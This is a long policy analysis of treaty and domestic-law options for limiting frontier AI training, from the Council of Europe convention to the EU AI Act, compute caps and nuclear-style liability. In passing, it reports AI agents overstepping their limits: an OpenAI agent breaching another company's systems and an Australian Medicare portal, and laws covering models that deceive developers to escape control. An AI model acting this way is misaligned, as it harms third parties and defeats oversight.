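The main treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, is meant to protect human rights and has not yet entered into force. General international law already obliges states to take some care that activities on their territory do not harm other countries, although no international court has applied that duty to an AI model. Neither limits what a developer may train. A new treaty could set such limits in several ways, which differ most in how quickly governments could change a limit when better algorithms make it too loose.

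### The Council of Europe convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a convention on AI. The convention requires each party to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024).

Most of its articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some goal, such as transparency, equality, privacy or reliability, and leave the choice of measures to the party. A country with good laws may therefore have little to change. The articles on remedies are more specific. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the people concerned must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest the system's decisions. Parties must also have a way of assessing and reducing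 risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate".

Article 16(4) comes closest to a prohibition. It requires each party to assess whether to ban or suspend any uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but a party that makes this assessment and decides against any ban has still complied.

The convention also has large exemptions:

- **National security:** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
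- **National defence:** Defence matters fall outside the convention altogether.
- **Research and development:** The convention does not cover work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A government could exempt work on a model's hacking skills from the treaty by describing it as protecting national security. The limit on the research exemption might have applied in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's test reached another company's systems and so arguably threatened people's privacy. A test that stayed on the developer's own computers would probably be exempt, however dangerous the model.

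The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" but lets it choose how. A party can apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change that choice later.

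By late October 2026, three parties or signatories had made such a declaration, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. Norway chose to apply the obligations directly, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the obligations through its AI Act to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union.

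The EU's choice gives the treaty more substance than a vague promise of appropriate measures would, because the AI Act is enforceable law. But the declaration covers only companies that sell, supply or use AI in Europe. It would not cover a research prototype that an American developer ran only on its own computers in California.

Each party must set up an independent mechanism at home to oversee compliance with the treaty, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a summary from a think tank that follows AI policy. Internationally, a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the governments that have joined, can recommend how to interpret the treaty, consider amendments and help to settle disputes amicably. Every party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that.

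The Council of Europe says the conference's findings help ensure that states comply. However, the conference cannot fine a party or order it to change a law, and it relies largely on governments' reports about themselves. Poirier and Hoffman's review of existing treaties found no measurable benefit from oversight or transparency without enforcement, so the domestic mechanisms will probably matter more.

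The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. When Albania signed a month later, the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories. Overheid.nl's list still showed 21 signatures and one ratification in late October. Signatories that have not ratified include the United States, Canada, Japan and Britain.

The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so it counts only towards the five. Because no EU country has signed separately, the three will probably have to come from members outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or Britain.

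Some websites wrongly say that the Council of Europe's AI treaty has already entered into force. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gave 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and reported that Britain, France and Norway had ratified the treaty, but none of the three has.

Even the EU, which already had the AI Act, took twenty months to go from signature to ratification. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which set out the text for approval, appeared nine months after the signing. The European Parliament then consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

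### What general international law already requires

Under the law of state responsibility, as the International Law Commission set it out in 2001, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Acts of a ministry, an army or a state laboratory are attributable to the state. A private company's acts normally aren't, unless the state directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own. So when OpenAI's agent got into the Australian Medicare portal, that was not an act of the United States.

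A state can still be responsible for failing to exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to stop activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other countries. This is a duty of effort, so a government that had licensed a developer, supervised it and acted on warnings would not be in breach just because harm occurred.

The duty has a long history outside AI:

- In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage in Washington State from the fumes of a privately owned smelter in British Columbia.
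- In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships. Albania must have known about the mines, the Court found, and it had given no warning.
- In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court said that a state may breach the duty by failing to regulate the emissions of private companies.

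Australia would struggle to win a claim over the Medicare breach. The damage was small, and OpenAI took weeks to notice what its agent had done, so the American government could hardly have known at the time. But a government can also fail in its duty if it should have known about a danger, and it is getting easier to show that a government should have known. After the break-in at Hugging Face and the nineteen events that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed, a host government can't easily argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent attacking a foreign system.

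Lawyers disagree about whether the duty extends to harm done through computers. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace, but Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established one.

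Some lawyers want to settle such questions without waiting for a treaty. Harold Koh, formerly the US State Department's chief lawyer, belongs to the Oxford Process, a group formed during the COVID-19 pandemic to clarify how existing law applies to cyber operations. More than 100 leaders in the field signed each of its statements, and the group also plans to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. In September 2026, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI, in response to warnings from the heads of technology companies. Statements by lawyers are not binding, but governments and courts can draw on them when deciding what the law requires.

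A bolder argument holds that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. It relies on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious and irreversible harm. The principle is a weak basis for a claim against any particular state, because governments disagree about whether it is a general rule of law.

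General international law has an advantage over a new treaty because it binds the United States and China without ratification. But it works mostly after a breach, when the responsible state must stop the breach and repair the damage, and compensation would be little use after an engineered pandemic. Nobody has defined reasonable care for a government that hosts a frontier developer. A treaty could define it by listing minimum requirements, such as a licence for large training runs, supervision of models in internal use and prompt notice to any country whose systems an AI agent enters.

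### The 2025 call for red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and politicians, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree on binding prohibitions, which, unlike a duty of care, specify what a state must never do. Their statement, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, set the end of 2026 as the target. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) gives using AI to launch nuclear weapons and using it for mass surveillance as two examples of what they wanted to ban. Their aim, according to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* (2025), was to protect society from AI's most dangerous applications.

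By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on a binding set of red lines. The Lima promise on nuclear weapons came before the call, and the Shenzhen understanding came later. Both are only political commitments. The United States and China have made no comparable promise about mass surveillance.

The call's target of fifteen months was probably always too short. The Council of Europe began work on its convention in 2019 and took five years to adopt it, even though the governments involved mostly shared its aims. Even if governments met Guterres's deadline for the global framework he requested, it would arrive about a year after the call's target.

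The examples also show a limit of banning uses. A rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons is easy to write and applies to the few governments that have them. But a ban on use would not stop a company from training a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and a thief who stole the model would ignore the ban. To address that danger, a treaty has to cover training and security as well as use.

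### A framework convention with later protocols

A framework convention starts with general duties and leaves the difficult limits for later. For frontier AI, governments might proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a convention that obliges each party to license its developers, report serious incidents and share evidence about risks. It also sets up a conference of the parties and a scientific body.
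2. They negotiate a protocol that limits training or requires particular safeguards. A protocol is a treaty in its own right, so it binds only the states that ratify it.
3. They put the numbers, such as a compute threshold, in an annex that the conference can change without sending the whole protocol back to national parliaments.

The ozone treaties are the best precedent. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol followed two and a half years later and required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damage ozone. In 1990 the parties decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

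The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten limits on listed chemicals quickly, through an "adjustment". They try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each state has to ratify. The amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, was agreed in October 2016 and entered into force 27 months later.

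The same approach can stall, as it did with climate change. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets, agreed in Kyoto in 1997, did not enter into force until 2005. The United States joined the convention and helped negotiate the protocol's limits, but never ratified the protocol.

Only a small number of companies make frontier AI, as was the case with CFCs, and this makes a treaty easier. A treaty on AI is harder in another respect, because the chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while nobody has a substitute that would earn an AI developer as much money as a more capable model.

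Voting rules would also be hard to settle. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds majority must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose a limit on the other. Negotiators could copy this for AI by requiring a majority of the states that host frontier developers and a majority of the rest, which would give middle powers a say. But with only two host states, the United States and China, a majority of the hosts means both, so either could block any change.

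The Council of Europe's treaty would be an awkward basis for a protocol on frontier training, because it leaves out defence and most research, and China took no part in drafting it. It could still serve as one in theory, since its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues.

### The draft by Scher and colleagues

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, instead put the limits in the first text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. Their draft would halt development of more capable general-purpose models, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing ones.

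Article I forbids each party to develop artificial superintelligence or to permit anyone within its jurisdiction to do so. The draft defines this as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely wait to see whether a model met that definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The limits themselves are numbers of operations:

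| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Below 10²² operations** | No report or approval needed |
| **Between 10²² and 10²⁴** | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| **Above 10²⁴** | Prohibited |
| **Further training of an existing model, above 10²³** | Prohibited |

The ban starts at a hundredth of the compute threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is over the limit, so nobody could legally train a new model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and better algorithms will get more out of the same compute. A numerical limit also leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "dangerous model". Scher and colleagues compare theirs with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and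 the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer's government must hand over the training code, give supervised access to all the data and estimate the total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the site and approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement's technical body can order a pause if the model begins to show worrying abilities, and it can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

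The controls on chips make these limits harder to evade. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. If they run at half of that speed, which is realistic for training, the time needed to reach the ban is

10²⁴ ÷ (0.8 × 10¹⁶ per second) ≈ 4 years

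so secretly training a prohibited model on one unmonitored cluster would be very slow. The same cluster would pass the 10²² threshold for reporting in about fifteen days, however, so that rule depends much more on honesty or on other ways of finding out.

Better algorithms would weaken both rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After two years at that pace, a developer could match the capability of a 10²⁴ run with a ninth of the compute, which 16 chips could supply in a little over five months. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a compute limit last. The estimate dates from 2024, and faster progress since then would weaken the rules sooner.

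An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Initially, its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree on every new policy. A technical body under a director-general would propose changes to the limits, and either power could veto them. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of permitted chip clusters or the scope of the research ban. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both powers approved it.

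All other countries would accept the same limits without a vote. The council could invite some of them to its discussions, and Scher and colleagues expect it to admit states with significant power or special leverage over AI development. The Netherlands and South Korea would have a good claim to membership. But the council decides by consensus, so every new member could also block decisions. The agreement would have many members but would not be multipolar governance in any strong sense. For Taiwan, the draft suggests copying the arrangement under which international inspectors visit its nuclear sites although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

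Whether the draft is a good idea depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and that a shorter pause might not give researchers enough time to learn how to control superintelligence. They acknowledge the drawbacks, which include lost benefits from better models, the end of the American lead and monitoring powers that governments could abuse. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or who expects better models to help solve the safety problem, would conclude that these drawbacks outweigh the benefits of a halt.

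They also concede that governments aren't yet willing to sign such a text, and propose working towards one in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and transparency. For now, the draft is more useful as a list of what a real limit would have to specify. The political texts of 2026 contain no figure for training compute, no rule for counting it and no procedure for changing the figure.

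### A resolution of the Security Council

Unlike a treaty, a decision of the UN Security Council can bind all 193 UN members at once, because each of them agreed in the UN Charter to carry out such decisions. The Council would first have to find that frontier AI threatens international peace. It has interpreted such threats broadly, and in 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was one. The Council could then impose duties on every state if nine of its fifteen members voted in favour and none of the five permanent members used its veto.

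The Council did this in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush had asked for it. The resolution aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and smugglers. It requires every state to:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain such weapons;
- pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use them;
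- secure the materials, with accounting, physical protection, and border and export controls.

A similar resolution on AI might require every state to forbid unlicensed training above a threshold, track large stocks of chips and make developers report dangerous incidents. Each state would write its own laws to meet these requirements. The resolution would bind every UN member, so a developer could not escape the rules by moving to a member state that had opted out.

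An AI resolution would need different wording from Resolution 1540, which defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Under that definition, a government could exempt its favourite developer by giving it a licence with no conditions. The new text would have to set minimum conditions for a licence and say whether they also applied to a state's own laboratories. Resolution 1540 was easier for the permanent members to accept because it did not restrict their own weapons.

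The record on compliance is also mixed. The Council asked for first reports within six months, but two years later 62 states had not sent one. Most eventually did. The resolution calls for "appropriate effective" laws without defining them, and the committee that follows up on it cannot punish anyone. Many poorer states lacked the staff to write the laws and control their borders, and they would face the same problem with AI chips.

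Before the vote in 2004, India, Pakistan and other states questioned whether fifteen governments should make laws for the whole world. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, still voted in favour. A resolution on AI would reach more countries than any treaty, but most of them would have no part in writing it. It would also need the support of Trump, who opposes global rules on AI.

### How quickly the limits could change

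The three designs differ in what they would prohibit and in who could change the rules:

| Design | What it would prohibit | Who decides changes | How fast a limit could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework convention with protocols** | Nothing at first; later, whatever a protocol covers | The parties, by a two-thirds vote if they copy the Montreal Protocol | About six months for an adjustment; years for a new protocol |
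| **Draft by Scher and colleagues** | Training above 10²⁴ operations, large unmonitored chip clusters and some research | The United States and China, by consensus | At once, for thirty days; longer only if both agree |
| **Security Council resolution** | Whatever the Council specifies, probably unlicensed training | Nine of fifteen members, with no veto | Days in theory, whenever the permanent members agree |

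The speed of adjusting a compute limit matters because better algorithms produce more capability from the same amount of compute. At the pace that Scher and colleagues cite, this has the same effect as tripling the limit every year. The limit would effectively rise by a factor of about 1.7 during a six-month adjustment, and by a factor of about 12 during a 27-month wait for ratification like the one for the amendment on hydrofluorocarbons.

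The Security Council is in principle the fastest route, but only when its five permanent members, who are rivals, agree. Since 2004, it has extended the Resolution 1540 committee several times without changing the resolution's central duties. Members of the Montreal Protocol took longer over each change, but they tightened its limits, partly because no single government could stop them.

An emergency power like the director-general's would deal with sudden advances better than either of these, but its limits would lapse after thirty days unless both powers approved them. If a new training method helped Chinese developers more than American ones, Beijing could end a tighter limit by withholding its approval, and Washington could do the same in the opposite case. The draft could instead keep an emergency limit in force until both powers voted to lift it. Neither could then end an inconvenient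 limit alone, though both might hesitate to give one official that much power over their companies.

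## Laws that bind the companies

Treaties bind states, so a treaty limit on training reaches a developer only through domestic law and a regulator with the power to enforce it. The European Union, California and China already have laws that apply to frontier developers, none of which came from a treaty. These laws mainly require companies to run tests, publish information or file reports, and none caps what a company may train.

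Governments could write treaties that bind companies directly, but they have rarely done so. One exception is deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the international seabed signs a contract with an international authority, and the two can take disputes to a special chamber of a tribunal in Hamburg. A member state still has to sponsor the company. The arrangement works because nobody owns that seabed, so the company needs the authority's permission to mine there. A data centre in Texas, by contrast, is on American territory, where only American authorities can search it or fine its owner.

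### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best-developed example of a treaty that reaches private companies through their governments. It bans chemical weapons, but many of the ingredients have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, goes into inks and is one chemical step away from mustard gas. The convention therefore lets companies keep making such chemicals and obliges governments to watch them. A duty reaches a factory in four steps:

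1. **Treaty:** Article VI requires each party to ensure that toxic chemicals under its jurisdiction serve only peaceful purposes, and Article VII requires it to pass criminal laws, according to VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from a London non-profit.
2. **Statute:** The party's parliament turns these duties into offences, permits and reporting rules.
3. **Regulator:** A National Authority, which every party must set up, collects reports from companies and passes the required information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.
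4. **Company:** The factory's owner reports its chemicals, admits inspectors and risks prosecution at home for refusing.

States handle the middle steps differently. Australia's statute provides for permits, national inspectors and forfeiture (Australian Government, 1994). India's bill required companies to register before handling relevant chemicals (reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes a chain of offices from the national industry ministry down to counties with a large chemical industry.

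What a company must declare depends on the chemical and the amount. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. For most chemicals on the second list, including thiodiglycol, a plant must make a declaration if it handles more than one tonne a year. For the third list, which includes phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War and now used to make plastics, the threshold is 30 tonnes produced a year.

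OPCW inspectors then visit some of the larger declared plants to check the declarations. They give at least 48 hours' notice for a plant on the second list and 120 hours for one on the third. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 710 OPCW inspections of all kinds in China by March 2025, so even a state that guards its secrets closely has repeatedly let foreign inspectors in.

The criminal laws must also cover a state's citizens abroad. A similar rule for AI would let the United States prosecute American executives who trained a prohibited model in a rented data centre overseas.

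The second step is the weak point. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) found that 166 of the 193 parties had reported an implementing law by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect. Only 130 had laws covering all seven minimum measures, such as penalties and import and export controls. Of the 27 parties that had reported no law, only nine answered the latest request for an update. The figures are also self-reported by states.

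Powerful states can also have gaps in the laws that carry out a treaty. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the implementing law until October 1998, and inspections of private American plants began only in 2000. The law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the convention itself doesn't allow. Congress could easily treat a frontier AI treaty the same way.

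The same structure would carry over to AI fairly well:

| Element | Chemical Weapons Convention | Possible equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Tonnes of a listed chemical per year | Operations used in a training run |
| **Declaration** | Yearly report on each plant | Advance notice of large runs and a list of large data centres |
| **Inspection** | Visits to declared plants | Visits to data centres and access to test records |
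| **Criminal law** | Making or using chemical weapons, at home or abroad | Training without a licence, at home or abroad |

Missing laws in 27 small states would matter less for AI at first, because few countries host anyone who could break the rules. The bigger difference is that a cap on training would restrict frontier developers' main product, while chemical companies gave up almost no business under the convention. The main American chemical industry association lobbied for the convention.

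### The EU AI Act

An EU regulation applies directly to companies in all 27 member states, without the need for national statutes. The AI Act is one such regulation. Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, with some exceptions for open-source models.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can try to show that its model is an exception. Otherwise, under Article 55, it must:

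- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Its new powers include demanding documents, getting access to models and ordering a provider to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

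The Commission can also order independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can restrict a model's sale and fine a company merely for refusing an information request, wherever the company is headquartered. For a developer with many European customers, losing the market would probably hurt more than the fine.

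Article 55 is brief, so a Code of Practice fills in the details. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code doesn't automatically satisfy the Act. Schwab and colleagues point out that only official harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and none yet exists for general-purpose models.

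The Code also lets companies define their own tiers of risk. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) gives an example. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, a new model met its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it said the model did not pose the risk the threshold was meant to capture. In May it rewrote the threshold. The company may well have had good reasons, but when a regulator enforces limits that companies write themselves, the companies can easily change them.

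The Act has other gaps. It requires providers to test their models, but not to use an outside evaluator, and Article 55 does not specify how many days they have to report an incident. The Act also applies mainly to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it might not cover a prototype like the one in the Hugging Face case.

### California, New York and Congress

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The EU's rules apply to models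 placed on the market, so they would largely not cover this internal use. The maximum fine under the California law is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The fine for a repeat violation can reach $3 million. Companies that spend billions of dollars on data centres would be affected mostly by the publicity from a fine that size.

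The definition of an incident is a more serious limitation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both state laws generally count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death or injury, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal hurt nobody, so the company probably wouldn't have had to report it under either law unless the model had also deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

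American states have passed AI laws despite pressure from the federal government. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three state laws on frontier developers that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, could have overridden. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes active federal opposition to state rules, but also an emerging consensus in the United States and abroad that developers should publish safety frameworks.

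Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills in September 2026, the same month as Trump's voluntary accord with AI executives, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three stronger proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

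| Proposal | Status | Who tests the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Introduced in July 2026 and since revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability and possible limits on the pace of development |

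LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the original bill, which went to two House committees. Its lead Republican, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

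The SAFE AI draft is the most relevant to an international agreement. It would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release, and would let the regulator enforce limits on how fast capabilities grow. If the United States later agreed to a cap on training, it would already have a law to impose it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem.

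### China's rules

China's main rules for general-purpose models are the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China must control illegal content. If their services could influence public opinion, they must also register their algorithms and pass a security assessment, in which much of the testing concerns political content.

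Bello notes that the first draft of these measures covered systems before their release, but the final version exempted them. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model and use it internally without triggering the measures. Beijing probably has more control than written law gives it, since officials can press a company informally or restrict its access to chips and capital. Other governments can't verify this pressure, so under a treaty, China would need to put its rules for developers in writing.

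### Binding rules in twenty middle powers

Schwab and colleagues published the most detailed survey of other countries' rules in August 2026. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas:

- assessing large-scale risks;
- evaluating models;
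- prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

The team found 101 relevant documents and divided them into 382 provisions. An AI model helped extract most of these, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The team also recorded 205 cases where a completed search had found no rule, so that readers would not mistake them for gaps in the search.

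Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of them and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none. Britain had 12, but none of them imposed a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

The gap is clearest in evaluation, where six of 136 provisions were in binding law. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But the paper's detailed findings also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as binding on developers. The discrepancy may arise because that article calls for companies to make an effort to have high-impact AI certified. Either way, only the EU has a clear duty of this kind.

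Reporting rules are just as patchy. Ten jurisdictions impose no duty of their own to report serious incidents, and only three provisions in the sample set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are European, and the third covers AI in Brazil's courts.

The 22% figure needs some care because the researchers built their categories partly from the EU's own law, which made the EU likely to score well, left out defence, and counted provisions without weighing them. Guidance can also put real pressure on companies even when it isn't legally binding. A Japanese expert told the team that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores its central bank's guidance risks its licence. But this pressure falls mainly on banks and government suppliers, which use models and rarely build them.

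Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit. Middle powers could give such bodies legal authority without waiting for the United States or China, and doing so would be a practical way to prepare for a treaty.

### Whether one market can set the rules for everyone

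Companies often apply the rules of a strict market worldwide because running two systems costs more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect". For instance, many companies changed how they handled personal data to comply with the EU's privacy law, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. If AI worked the same way, the EU could bind American developers' conduct everywhere without a treaty.

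Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that the EU's rules don't change how companies treat customers elsewhere. A developer can build a model once, which is the expensive part, and sell it everywhere with different paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and other customers the legal minimum. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models if the EU's rules eventually require changes to the model itself.

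Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code of Practice already works at that level. Its safety measures apply to the model, and the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for signatories because making a different model for each market would cost too much.

A simple comparison shows when each side is right. Suppose that a safety measure costs a developer *A* if it applies the measure everywhere and *B* if it does so only in Europe, and that keeping two versions costs *D*. The developer will apply it everywhere if

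*A* ≤ *B* + *D*

and will leave the European market if even the cheaper option costs more than it earns there. For documents, *D* is close to zero. For a change made during training, *D* could be the price of training a second model.

Some of the Code's measures are hard to limit to one country, while others are easy to limit. Protecting a model's weights is hard to limit because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. Testing is too, since a dangerous result in a European evaluation also applies to the same model in the United States. But a developer can switch filters on a model's answers on or off by country, and it can sell a model elsewhere while holding it back from Europe. Meta held back versions of its Llama models that could process images in 2024, citing uncertainty over EU rules.

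Europe can therefore probably raise security and testing standards for the models that companies want to sell there, but it has much less influence over whether they build or release a dangerous model elsewhere. The differing thresholds also limit the reach of any single standard. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's heavier duties but below the thresholds in California and South Korea. Schwab and colleagues report that Leicht goes further and considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. The EU has already delayed parts of the Act, and Washington may retaliate against regulators who fine American companies.

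### A certificate for the home state

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a way to make market access cover training as well as sales, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Under their plan, an international organisation would certify states instead of companies or models:

1. Its members agree on minimum standards for how a government must oversee its AI developers.
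2. The organisation audits each government's laws and regulators, and certifies those that meet the standards.
3. Members ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states chips and other inputs.

A similar arrangement already works in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign governments on whether they supervise their airlines to international standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico amended its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023.

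The certificate improves on the EU's approach because it depends on the home regulator's work, so it can cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally. The home government supervises the company, so no foreign inspector needs to enter it.

The plan is much weaker when the uncertified state has the best models. Mexico needed the American market far more than Americans needed Mexican airlines. A middle power that banned American AI would cut off its own hospitals, banks and software companies from those models. Customs officers also can't easily tell which model a foreign company used to design a product. Certification would work best after the United States and China had joined, as a way to keep developers from moving to a country with no rules.

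### Liability on the nuclear model

Treaties can also make companies pay for harm abroad. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 on nuclear liability require their parties to put a common set of rules into national law:

- The operator of a nuclear plant pays for damage from an accident even if it did nothing wrong.
- Victims claim only from the operator, so they don't have to work out which supplier was at fault.
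- The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and the state may cap what it owes.
- The courts of one country hear the claims, and other parties enforce the judgment.

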